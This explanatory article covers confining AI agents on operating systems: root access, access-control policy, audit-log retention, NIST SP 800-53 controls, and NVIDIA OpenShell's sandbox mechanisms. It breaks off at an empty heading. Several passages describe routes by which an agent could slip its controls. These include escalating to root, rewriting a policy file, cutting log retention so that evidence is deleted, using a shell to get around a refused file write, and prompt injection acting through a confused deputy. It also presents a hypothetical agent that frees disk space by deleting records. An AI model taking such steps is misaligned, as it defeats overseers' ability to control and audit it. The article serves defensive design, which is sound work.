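# Limiting what AI agents may do inside an operating system: root access, security policy and audit logs

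## Root, policy and audit logs: the three limits explained

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it carry out tasks by running commands and calling tools. People use agents to write and test code, set up servers, install software and delete old files. Most agents run on ordinary computers, usually with all the permissions of the person who started them.

Operating systems can already restrict what a user or program may do on a machine that others depend on. For agents, three restrictions matter most. An agent should not gain root, the account on Unix-like systems that ordinary permission checks do not restrict. It should not change or bypass the policy, the machine-enforced rules about who may do what. It should also not delete, alter or shorten the audit log, which other people need to reconstruct what happened. Human administrators have worked under versions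 of all three restrictions for decades, but an agent is a program whose next action depends on whatever text it has just read.

### How an agent acts on a computer

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns that text into commands, file changes and network requests. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, illustrate this with a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness assembles a prompt from the request, the chat history, stored notes and descriptions of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns a structured response that names a tool and its arguments, perhaps a weather service and a city. The harness parses the response, runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals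 that the task is done or the harness reaches its maximum number of steps.

One common tool is a shell, which runs typed commands. When the model outputs a shell command, the harness starts a process, which is a running program. The process then sends requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start a program or connect to an address. Each request is a system call. Before the kernel grants one, it checks the subject, which is whatever the system identifies as making the request, such as a user account or a process.

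On most machines a process carries the identity of the user who started it. So if a developer starts an agent and the model outputs a command to delete a directory, the kernel receives a request from one of the developer's own processes. The request doesn't show whether the developer typed the command, the model chose it, or a sentence on a web page led the model to choose it.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from this arrangement. Ring 0 is the processor mode in which a kernel runs, but the title is figurative, since an agent started by an ordinary user still faces every check the kernel applies to that user. The agent has no lower level of authority inside itself. The user's instructions, file contents, tool output and downloaded add-ons all feed one model, and whatever the model outputs runs with the same permissions. Li and colleagues looked for agent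 counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. They judged that 11 had carried over intact and that 65 were missing, including privilege separation and tamper-proof audit. They based 84 of the 116 judgments on documentation and design, without an experiment, so the totals are best read as an informed estimate.

### Root and least privilege

In traditional Unix, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page, root processes bypass all kernel permission checks, while all other processes undergo full checking. Someone needs this power to install system software or repair another user's files. Windows administrator accounts and SYSTEM, the account under which core services run, are near equivalents.

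Privilege escalation means that a user or process gains permissions nobody granted it. It may involve a kernel flaw, or only a careless setting that lets an ordinary account run one program as root. An agent that an administrator starts from a root session does not need to escalate, because it has root from its first command.

Such a session conflicts with the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, states that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder had accidents in mind as much as attacks. A program with few privileges does little damage when it goes wrong, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Because the principle ties privileges to a job, it also implies that they should lapse when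 the job ends. An agent running under its user's account violates the principle from the start, because it may need only one project directory but can access every file the user can open.

Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into units called capabilities, which an administrator can grant separately. One lets a program set the clock, for example, and another lets it change the owner of a file. According to the Linux manual, the aim is that an attacker who takes over a program with a few capabilities can do less damage than one who takes over a program with root. The division is uneven, and one capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations that the manual's advice to kernel developers describes it as "the new root".

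### Policy, and who may change it

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, represents policy as a table. Each row is a subject, and each column is an object, such as a file, a device or another program. Each cell lists what the subject may do to the object (read, write or execute). An agent that runs under a person's account has no row of its own, so whoever writes the policy can't grant it less than the person has.

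Who may edit the table matters as much as what is in it. *Discretionary access control (DAC)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers systems in which the owner of an object decides who may use it. A user or process with access may be free to pass the information on, grant its privileges to others, or change the rules. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way. A developer who makes a file read-only can make it writable again, and so can any process that runs as that developer.

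Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets the rules and the owner cannot change them. NIST's *mandatory access control (MAC)* gives a military example in which the owner of a top-secret document cannot reclassify it as secret. Under NIST's definition, a subject cannot change the rules, pass its privileges to others, or change the security attributes of anything on the system.

A rule that stops an agent from writing to a directory is weak if it sits in a file that the agent's user owns, because the agent can rewrite it with the user's authority. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to find out whether a person could ever read a file, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people who have access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. Policy bypass means completing an action that the policy forbids. It can happen at any of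 these levels, or with the policy intact if there is a path to the same result that the policy does not check.

### Audit logs and retention

NIST defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses to the system and the operations performed in a given period. Its definition of *audit trail* adds that the record must be sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events. Audit retention is how long an organisation keeps these records before anyone may delete or overwrite them. An accurate log kept for only three days is no use to an investigator who arrives in the second week.

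For agents, "audit log" can refer to two different records. The kernel can keep a log of system calls, which the audited program has no part in writing. The harness keeps a transcript of the conversation and tool calls, which is far easier to read and often shows why a command ran. But Li and colleagues point out that the audited process writes the transcript itself, into files that the agent's own tools can modify. A transcript is therefore a good account of an honest run but weak evidence of whether an agent misbehaved.

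A tamper-evident record can be changed, but it is designed to make any change visible. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this approach to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but the next person to open the cabinet will notice. They doubted that it would work well inside a computer, where a clever attacker can repair the damage and undo any stored record of the tampering. The evidence therefore has to be kept where the attacker cannot reach it.

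### What counts as enforcement

When Anderson's study was written, the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and existing defences concentrated on keeping outsiders away. The study focused instead on a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run his own programs. An agent has the same kind of access, whatever its intentions, because its user has already let it in.

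The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, file or device. Anderson set three requirements for it:

- It must be tamper-proof. If the programs it governs can modify it, its checks are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
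- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The HIS 635, a machine of the period that ran the GCOS III operating system, had a memory check that was not always invoked. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the supervisor, the privileged part of the operating system, for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the check suspended. No one could have verified the supervisor as a monitor in its own right, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

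Li and colleagues argue that a rule in an agent's prompt, such as "never use root" or "never touch the logs", fails all of Anderson's criteria. The model may not follow the rule, so an action can go ahead without any check. The rule shares the model's input with the data it is supposed to control, so text in a web page or a file can override it. Its effect also depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can verify in the way Anderson meant. Pirch and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the instruction files of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine, and of similar systems. These files influence the model's output but do not enforce anything.

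Current models follow such instructions most of the time, which makes the instructions worth writing but doesn't make them a permission limit. Anderson's panel saw a similar problem with "tiger teams", which tried to break into systems to test them. A successful break-in revealed a flaw, but an unsuccessful one left the system's security unknown, since a more skilled team might have succeeded. Likewise, a hundred runs in which an agent leaves the logs alone are evidence only about those runs. Saltzer and Schroeder's category of "mistake prevention" fits such instructions, and they warned against claiming that a system with nothing more provides any security.

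Enforcement has to come from outside the model. A sandbox does this by limiting the files, network and system functions that a process can reach. Li and colleagues rate sandboxes on the host machine as meeting all three criteria. But an outside check is not enough if it covers only one path. In their tests on three coding agents, a shell command could complete a file write that the file tool had refused. Anderson also stated that a reference monitor requires positive identification of every user at all times, a condition that agents break. Even a monitor that works correctly will apply a user's permissions to an agent if it mistakes the agent for the user.

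### The confused deputy

Programs often act for someone else while holding authority of their own. *The Confused Deputy* tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about how this goes wrong. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form. The compiler kept statistics on its own use in a file in the system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

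The compiler had permission to write to the billing file and used it on behalf of a user who did not. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the person who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and could gain more. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

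Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability in the older sense, not the Linux one. This kind of capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The user would hand over a reference to the output file, but could not hand over a reference to the billing file without already having one.

Li and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which text from an outside source steers an agent, as the same problem. The agent holds its user's authority, and a stranger's text causes it to use that authority. The agent is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect, because injected text can determine the action as well as its target, whereas the Tymshare user could choose only which file the compiler wrote to. References of Hardy's kind would restrict what a misled model could access, which is also the argument for least privilege, but they would not stop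 the model from being misled.

### An agent that has to free disk space

Suppose an operator tells an agent to free fifty gigabytes on a server whose disk is nearly full. The agent has its own account, which may delete old build files in one directory. It deletes them and recovers four gigabytes. The rest of the space is in other users' temporary files, a system-owned software cache, and a year of audit records.

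Root access would let the agent into all of those directories. A policy file lists the places the agent may clear, and one more line would add the cache. The log settings keep records for 365 days, and if the agent changed that to 30, the server would soon delete about eleven months of them. The agent could choose any of these steps without malice or injected text, because each one frees space and the operator gave it no other measure of success.

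The mechanism that grants root access must also be the one that denies it to the agent. On a typical server, this is a small program that runs commands as root for users on a list, so the agent's account must not be on that list. If the operator starts the agent under a personal account that is on the list, the program will accept the agent's requests for root. This is why creating a separate account for the agent comes before almost everything else.

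The kernel must block the agent from editing the policy file. Discretionary permissions do this only if another account owns the file and the agent has no permission to write to it or replace it. If the agent's account owns the file, only a mandatory access control rule can reliably block the edit.

Protecting the log means keeping the agent away from both the records and the settings file for the program that deletes expired ones. People tend to forget the settings file. The deletion program has full authority over the records, so an agent that can edit its settings can get records deleted without touching them itself. This puts the program in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. The space that the records occupy is also set aside on purpose. The Art of Service's *audit log* page quotes a NIST control, AU-4, under which an organisation allocates enough storage to meet its retention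 requirement. If the log no longer fits, the remedy is a larger disk or a decision by whoever set the retention period.

Without root, the agent could still clear the software cache through a broker, a separate trusted program that checks an agent's request before performing a privileged action for it. The broker could offer only that one operation. It should work from a list of what it may delete, following Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that access decisions should be based on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in such a list tends to block something harmless and prompt a complaint, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through unnoticed. A broker is also a deputy, so it would repeat the Tymshare accident if it accepted any file name from the agent.

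All of this depends on refusing the agent root. Traditional root combines powers that the Linux manual lists separately, including bypassing file permissions, switching off kernel auditing or changing its filter rules, changing the configuration of Smack (one of Linux's mandatory access systems), and setting the flag that makes a file append-only. Root can also load modules into the kernel, which puts new code inside the component that does the checking. Granting the agent one of these powers instead of all of them only partly solves the problem. To clear other users' files, for example, the agent would need the power to bypass file permissions, which would also give it access to the policy file and the log if only ordinary permissions protect them.

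Root access also depends on policy. The list of who may become root is part of the policy, so an agent that can edit that list can give itself root. Shortening the log gives an agent no new power, but it can remove the only evidence that the agent gained root or loosened a rule.

A kernel can limit root by applying mandatory rules to it as well. However, NIST's definition lets an organisation exempt subjects that it trusts, and if a system exempts root, the rules do not restrict it. A machine can also send its audit records to a second machine as it produces them. Root on the first machine can then stop sending new records, but it has no authority over the copies already sent.

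## Rules for human administrators: NIST controls and legal retention periods

Someone must have root access on every shared machine, so organisations long ago developed limits on administrators who could rewrite the rules or erase the log. In the United States, the usual reference is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53. Federal agencies must apply it, and many companies follow it by choice or under contract.

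SP 800-53 is a catalogue of requirements called controls. Each control has a code, a short statement and, in most cases, enhancements that make it stricter. NIST's low, moderate and high baselines list the controls and enhancements a system needs, depending on how much harm a breach could do. Many statements leave blanks to fill in, such as which staff may hold a privileged account. FedRAMP's *Access Control* gives the values for these blanks for cloud services that federal agencies use. Elsewhere the organisation usually chooses the values, so two organisations can both comply and have very different protection.

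NIST wrote most of these controls with employees in mind, but its least-privilege control applies to users "or processes acting on behalf of users". An AI agent is such a process, so running one with all of its user's permissions usually doesn't meet the control as already written.

### Dividing an administrator's power

AC-5, separation of duties, is meant to make it hard for one person to abuse legitimate privileges without an accomplice. The organisation lists the duties that must be divided among different people and sets system permissions to match. In NIST's discussion of the control, staff who administer access control do not also administer audit functions. As a result, an administrator who grants himself a new permission leaves a record he can't remove, and the colleague who manages the log can't grant permissions.

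Some of the ten enhancements to AC-6, least privilege, govern who may have privileged access. An organisation that adopts them names the people who may use security functions, which include creating accounts, setting permissions and choosing which events the system records. It restricts privileged accounts to particular staff or roles. Those staff use an ordinary account for other work, so an administrator who has repaired a server doesn't read email in the same root session. Someone who starts an agent from a root session to tidy a project directory breaks this last rule.

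AC-6(10) prevents non-privileged users from executing privileged functions. NIST's examples of these include disabling, circumventing or altering security controls, so it covers changes to policy as well as the use of root. AC-6(9) requires a log entry whenever someone executes a privileged function, since authorised users may misuse these functions by accident or on purpose. STIG Viewer's *Log Use of Privileged Functions* places this logging rule in the moderate and high baselines, so low-impact systems are not required to follow it.

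Two other enhancements fit agents better than they fit most employees. AC-6(8) stops chosen programs from running with more privileges than the user who starts them, because a program with extra privileges can indirectly give its user powers that nobody assigned. Tymshare's compiler was such a program. AC-6(4) provides for separate processing domains, and one of NIST's examples is a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. A user can have additional privileges in the virtual machine while the physical machine stays restricted. An agent that needs root could have it inside the virtual machine.

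AC-3(2), dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve an especially dangerous command before it runs. NIST suggests rotating this duty among staff to make collusion less likely. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second approval when safety depends on an immediate response.

### Protecting the log from the people it covers

AU-9 requires an organisation to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named staff when it detects any of these. NIST counts log settings as audit information, so the control also covers the retention setting in the disk-space example.

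Three of the seven enhancements to AU-9 limit what privileged users may do to the log. AU-9(4) lets only some of them manage logging, because a privileged user who is being audited could block the auditing or modify the records. Traditional root does not meet this requirement. AU-9(6) gives chosen privileged users read-only access to the log. AU-9(5) requires two people to approve deleting or moving audit records.

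The remaining enhancements are meant to protect the records if someone takes over the audited machine anyway. AU-9(2) puts the records on a physically different system, and AU-9(7) puts them on one with a different operating system, so that a single flaw is less likely to expose both the machine and its records. AU-9(1) requires storage hardware that can be written only once, such as a recordable disc. A USB drive with a write-protection switch doesn't count, because someone can turn the switch off.

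AU-9(3) adds cryptographic protection. One method uses a hash, a short value calculated from the records that changes if anyone alters them. The system signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. This reveals alterations but doesn't stop anyone from deleting the file. If the log and the secret key are on the same machine, an intruder with root can sign a false version.

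Open Security Architecture, a reference site that reproduces the catalogue, lists restricted log administration under the moderate and high baselines, but separate storage and cryptographic protection only under high. A moderate-impact system can therefore meet its baseline with every audit record on the machine that its administrator controls. That may be acceptable when the administrator is an employee who would lose his job for wiping a log, but it is a poor risk to take with an agent that has root. An organisation that runs such an agent would do well to adopt separate storage whatever the system's rating.

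### How long organisations must keep records

AU-11, the control on audit record retention, sets no fixed retention period. The organisation chooses a period that is consistent with its own records policy and long enough to support investigations after an incident and meet any legal requirement. NIST's discussion adds that records should stay available for subpoenas, law enforcement and freedom-of-information requests. An enhancement covers long-term records, which the organisation may have to convert to newer formats to keep them readable.

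The European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, can change that period. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. A coding agent on a developer's laptop would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that acts as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure could.

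This minimum does not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The payment card industry has a stricter rule that already applies. Its data security standard, PCI DSS, requires businesses that store, process or transmit card data to keep audit logs for at least twelve months, with the most recent three months immediately available for analysis. The rule applies to the systems whether a person or a program acts on them, so it covers an agent that works on a payment server.

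Long retention periods matter because people often discover incidents late. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, cites delays of 72 and 84 days before discovery or notice, and argues for keeping records long enough and out of an agent's reach. The article is a security vendor's opinion piece, and two cases don't establish a typical delay, but they show that a thirty-day log can contain nothing useful by the time someone looks. Both delays are shorter than PCI DSS's three months, the longer one by about a week.

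An agent that cut retention from 365 days to 30 to free disk space would put a payment company in breach of PCI DSS. Whether the change would violate AU-11 depends on the retention period the organisation chose. If its written policy still requires a year, a reviewer can find the discrepancy by comparing the policy with the setting on the machine. AU-11 contains nothing to block the change, so the organisation has to rely on AU-9 for that.

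### What carries over to agents

The technical controls apply to AI agents with little change. A log kept on another machine, where the agent's account can't access it, works the same way whether a person or a model chose the command. Controls that depend on a person's identity, attention or fear of punishment are harder to apply to agents.

The first problem is that many agents log in as their users. This turns a personal account into a shared one, and NIST already warns organisations about shared accounts, which make it hard to hold anyone accountable. AU-10, a control on non-repudiation, requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, performed a given action, and that evidence is weaker when an agent uses that person's credentials. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that logs attribute agents' actions to the human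 user, so investigators can't tell who was responsible.

Excess permissions are more dangerous when given to an agent than to an employee, because an agent can work through many tools and data sources in a short time. Employees often have access to files they never open, and reviewers may tolerate this for years. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes an August 2026 NIST blog post on the consequences of giving an agent too many permissions. The agent may delete datasets or code, or find exposed credentials and use them to extend its access.

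Human approval is a weaker safeguard at that speed. Dual authorisation works when requests are occasional and two people think about each one. According to @IT, NIST warned that users who face constant requests may start to approve them by reflex, much as people do with repeated login prompts. The log would then show a human approval for an action that nobody had considered. NIST described one alternative, a "flight plan", which is a range of actions that someone approves in advance, with a mechanism to stop the agent if it goes outside that range. This lets people make the decision when they have time to consider it. The plan still has to be narrow enough to restrict the agent meaningfully, which is difficult when nobody knows exactly what the task will require.

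Agents may also exist for only a few minutes. *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, from Infosys, a consultancy that sells such work, describes a planning agent that starts a second agent for part of a task and ends it after a single tool call. A quarterly review of permissions would miss the second agent. This is a problem for AC-6(7), which requires periodic reviews, but less of one for the NIST catalogue as a whole, which also has enhancements for creating accounts automatically while a system runs and for removing temporary ones after a set time. The log is a harder problem because it must be kept for months after the agent has ended. An entry that gives only the name of a deleted account is of little use unless the organisation has also kept a record of what the account was, who started it and for what task.

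Separation of duties relies on two people having different interests and judgement, which two copies of one model may not have. A manipulated document that leads the first copy to request a harmful change may well lead the second to approve it. Separate accounts still help, because each copy can do only part of the job, but approval by a second copy adds much less protection than approval by a second person. A human reviewer or a fixed program that applies written rules would be a better check.

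An organisation can dismiss an administrator who deletes a log, and a court can convict him, but there is no obvious way to punish an agent. Logs also deter people who know that someone will read them, and there is no good reason to assume that they deter a model in the same way. They remain useful for investigations, but organisations have to rely more on permissions for prevention. Enterprise Security Tech quotes a commentator, Surace, who wants every agent to have a human owner to approve what it can do and which systems it can access. The organisation could then hold the owner responsible, although an owner who can't follow thousands of actions would mostly be answering for the permissions he approved.

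### NIST's 2026 work on agent identity

NIST began its project on these problems in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents inside organisations, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Most of the paper's substance is in its questions to the public, including how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions it can't fully predict, and how it can connect an agent's action to a human authorisation.

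Another question was how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way. That wording would allow the agent to write its own record, which would have the same weakness as a harness transcript. Preventing later changes would not help if the record was false or incomplete from the start, and nothing outside the model can confirm what it says it intended.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, which led to the August post. In that post, NIST wrote that many of the problems had troubled identity management for decades. On 27 October, another blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), set out ten design principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for,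 and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with a human involved when the risks are higher. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try.

The tenets also call for a record of actions that is tamper-evident and that the agent cannot alter. This is stricter than tamper evidence alone because it also denies the agent write access to existing records. Biometric Update's summary does not mention a retention period.

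These principles are not a binding standard. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with detailed instructions. On 15 September, NIST (2026) completed related guidelines on protecting tokens, the digital credentials that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. The guidelines can help prevent the theft of an agent's credentials, but they don't cover how much access the agent should have.

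NIST has also started to plan for incidents. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for AI developers whose agents bypass operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that developers should confirm containment before agents resume work. A NIST workshop report in November covered the evidence such incidents leave. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. They therefore depend on the original record more than they would with conventional software, and that record has to identify the model, the data sources and the agent's permissions at the time.

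NIST has come closest to extending SP 800-53 itself with a set of overlays, which adapt the controls to particular kinds of system. Their title, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, uses "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST has proposed one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but by 20 October the project page offered only an annotated outline, labelled a discussion draft, for a different category, predictive AI.

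## Keeping agents from root on Linux: NVIDIA OpenShell

NIST's principles call for agents to have their own identities and minimal access, but don't specify how to provide them. One well-documented attempt to do this on Linux is OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents in sandboxes. OpenShell gives an agent a non-root account, then uses several Linux kernel features to stop it from becoming root later. Most of these features are older than AI agents, and other agent sandboxes also rely on them.

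### Where the agent runs

OpenShell normally runs the agent in a container, a group of processes that use the host machine's kernel but have their own view of files, networks and other processes. A trusted program called the supervisor runs outside that container. With Docker and Podman, two common container tools, the supervisor runs in its own container, and the agent's container has no network connection.

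According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, when the agent tries to open a connection, a small program in its container called the sandbox runtime intercepts the request. The runtime identifies the program responsible and passes the request to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the request against the policy, adds any credentials the policy allows and opens the real connection itself. The runtime makes no policy decisions, because it is on the same side of the boundary as the agent.

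The kernel, not the supervisor, decides whether to allow requests to open a file or start a program, using rules that the runtime sets up before the agent starts. The supervisor delays the agent's launch until it has confirmed the boundary, and the runtime freezes the agent if the supervisor disconnects.

NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* describes an earlier version that ran the supervisor inside the sandbox. The supervisor needed extra privileges to set up the network, so a privileged program ran close to the agent. In the current design, the runtime starts as an ordinary user and stops if it has any special privileges. Taking over the runtime therefore gives an agent no route to root.

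### A short policy

The operator describes the sandbox in a policy file. The example below follows the format in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* and suits the agent that has to free disk space. In this example, the operator has made the directory of old build files available in the container as `/builds`.

```yaml
version: 1

filesystem_policy:         # fixed once the sandbox exists
  read_only:
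    - /usr                 # installed programs
    - /lib
    - /proc
    - /dev/urandom
    - /etc                 # system settings
    - /var/log             # the agent can read logs, not edit them
  read_write:
    - /builds              # the agent may delete files here
    - /tmp
    - /dev/null

landlock:                  # also fixed
  compatibility: hard_requirement   # no start with missing rules

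process:                   # also fixed
  run_as_user: sandbox     # OpenShell rejects "root" and "0"
  run_as_group: sandbox

network_policies: {}       # no connections; can change during a run
```

OpenShell checks the policy file before it creates the sandbox. It rejects the policy if `run_as_user` or `run_as_group` is `root` or `0`, the kernel's ID for root. It also rejects a policy that makes the whole file system writable. The agent can't access any path the file doesn't list.

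A non-root account can still have too much power. The kernel identifies accounts by number, and NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that an agent gets every permission its account number has on files the operator brings into the container. Low numbers often belong to system accounts. If the operator picks a number that owns the audit records and shares a writable directory containing them, the agent can delete the records without root access.

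To change the policy's file or process section, the operator has to destroy the sandbox and create another. But an agent in an existing sandbox can propose a new network rule, and a program outside the sandbox checks what access the rule would add. If the check finds a risk, such as a new destination that would receive credentials, the change has to wait for a person to review it.

When an operator sets rules for individual web requests, OpenShell by default logs requests that break the rules but still forwards them. It blocks them only if the policy also contains `enforcement: enforce`. NVIDIA recommends starting in the logging mode to find mistakes in the rules, but until the operator switches to enforcement, forbidden requests such as deletions still go through.

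### What happens to a sudo command

Suppose the agent has emptied `/builds` and still needs more space. It outputs `sudo apt clean`, which on Debian and Ubuntu systems deletes the cache of downloaded software packages. The harness starts a shell, which calls the kernel to run `sudo`.

On an ordinary machine, `sudo` works because its file has the setuid bit set. When a process runs a setuid program, the kernel gives the program the identity of the file's owner, which for `sudo` is root. `sudo` therefore starts as root, checks whether the user is on its list of permitted users, and runs the requested command if so.

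This arrangement is risky because the user who starts a setuid program controls much of its environment. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that Linux forbids ordinary processes from changing which directory counts as the top of the file system, because they could then present a setuid program with a false password file. Kernel developers dealt with several such problems one at a time, then added a general solution in Linux 3.5, released in 2012, a flag called `no_new_privs`.

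OpenShell requires this flag before the agent starts. Once it is set, running a new program can't give a process powers it didn't already have. The kernel ignores the setuid mark and file capabilities (individual root powers attached to a program). If the container includes `sudo`, it runs under the agent's own account rather than as root, so it exits with an error.

NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox runs AI agents as unprivileged processes* (2026), a marketing page, gives a simpler explanation, which is that the sandbox contains no `sudo` and no accessible setuid programs. Whether that is true depends on what the operator puts in the container. The flag works whatever the container includes, so it is the better reason for confidence.

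**Capabilities.** The agent might then try `apt clean` without `sudo`. The cache belongs to root, so clearing it requires the Linux capability that bypasses file permissions. The agent's process has no capabilities, so it can't clear the cache, load code into the kernel, change the audit rules or reconfigure the network.

`no_new_privs` only stops a process from gaining privileges by running a new program. A process that already has the right capability could still become root by changing its own user ID to zero, which the empty capability sets prevent. NVIDIA (2026), on another marketing page, claims that OpenShell blocks the system calls for changing user, but the security guide's list of blocked calls doesn't include them. The difference probably doesn't matter here, because an ordinary process without capabilities can't use those calls to become root.

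Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting processes, checks file access separately from file permissions. A process restricts itself by giving the kernel a set of rules, each naming a directory and the operations allowed in it. The example policy doesn't include `/var/cache`, where the packages are, so Landlock would block their deletion even if an administrator had made the cache writable by everyone. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock LSM* (2026) specifies that Landlock can add restrictions to a system's other access controls but can't loosen them.

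OpenShell needs at least the version of Landlock in Linux 6.2, because earlier versions didn't restrict truncation, which shortens or empties a file. Under an earlier version, a process without Landlock permission to write to a log might still have been able to empty it, if ordinary permissions allowed that.

OpenShell won't start without a set of Landlock rules that, among other things, hides the runtime's private channel to the supervisor. By default, it may skip rules in the operator's policy that it can't apply and report a high-severity finding. The `hard_requirement` line in the example makes it refuse to start instead. In an older version of the guide, NVIDIA described a weaker default, under which OpenShell would run an agent without Landlock protection if the kernel didn't support Landlock.

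**Seccomp** is a kernel feature that checks system calls against a filter. It can stop a process from getting round file rules by other means, such as mounting another file system over a protected directory or reading another program's memory. The filter examines which call the process made and the numbers passed with it, and can refuse the call before the kernel carries it out. It can't reliably check file names, because a process passes those as memory addresses, which is one reason OpenShell also uses Landlock.

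OpenShell's filters refuse calls that mount file systems, load kernel modules, replace the running kernel or inspect other processes. They also allow only a few types of socket, the endpoints through which programs communicate. One of these, netlink, lets programs exchange messages with the kernel, but OpenShell permits only the kind of message used to list network interfaces. This also blocks the messages that change the kernel's audit settings, so an agent would have to both bypass the filter and gain capabilities it lacks to turn auditing off.

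Operators can't adjust the filters, which removes one source of mistakes. But for most system calls, OpenShell uses a list of what to refuse, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's rule. For sockets, NVIDIA has already switched from forbidding three types, as in an older version of the guide, to permitting only a short list, as in the current one. The same change would be much harder for system calls in general, because agents run compilers, package managers and test suites that together use a large part of the kernel.

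**Namespaces.** Even a successful `apt clean` would not have freed the space the operator wanted. A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system. A mount namespace determines which file systems the agent can see, so `/var/cache` in the container is a different directory from `/var/cache` on the host. The agent would have emptied only the small cache that came with the container.

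OpenShell therefore works better for an agent that edits files the operator has shared with it than for one that administers the host. None of these mechanisms can permit an individual administrative task, such as clearing the host's package cache, so the operator still needs a broker for that.

### Why the agent can't remove the limits

The runtime sets most of these limits on a process just before that process becomes the agent. A process that restricts itself this way cannot undo it, because Linux provides no way to unset `no_new_privs` or remove a seccomp filter. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock*, a process restricted by Landlock can likewise add restrictions but never remove its policy.

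Letting a process undo its limits would defeat their purpose. Landlock's developers assumed that a process using it might already be compromised, and the kernel can't distinguish a legitimate request to lift a restriction from a malicious one. The safe rule is therefore to let a process add restrictions but never remove them.

The limits also have to cover child processes, the processes that another process starts, because an agent does almost everything through them. For example, it starts a shell, which starts a compiler, which starts other programs. If a child began without its parent's restrictions, the agent's first shell command would escape them. When a process creates a child, the kernel copies the `no_new_privs` flag, the seccomp filters and the Landlock rules to it, and they stay in place when the child loads a different program. The Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS* (2026)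 adds that an investigator can check a running process's flag in its status file.

A child process can add its own Landlock rules, but the kernel allows an access only if every set of rules, inherited and new, permits it. If the agent writes a program that adds rules permitting changes to `/etc`, the kernel still refuses the changes because the original rules allow only reading there.

Processes that the agent didn't start don't inherit its restrictions. Many machines have services that already run as root and accept requests, including some that start containers or scheduled jobs. If an operator gives the agent a connection to one of these, the service becomes a confused deputy, using its own root privileges to carry out the agent's requests. No kernel setting can make up for giving an agent access to a service that will run anything it is sent as root.

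### Root in a container and root on the host

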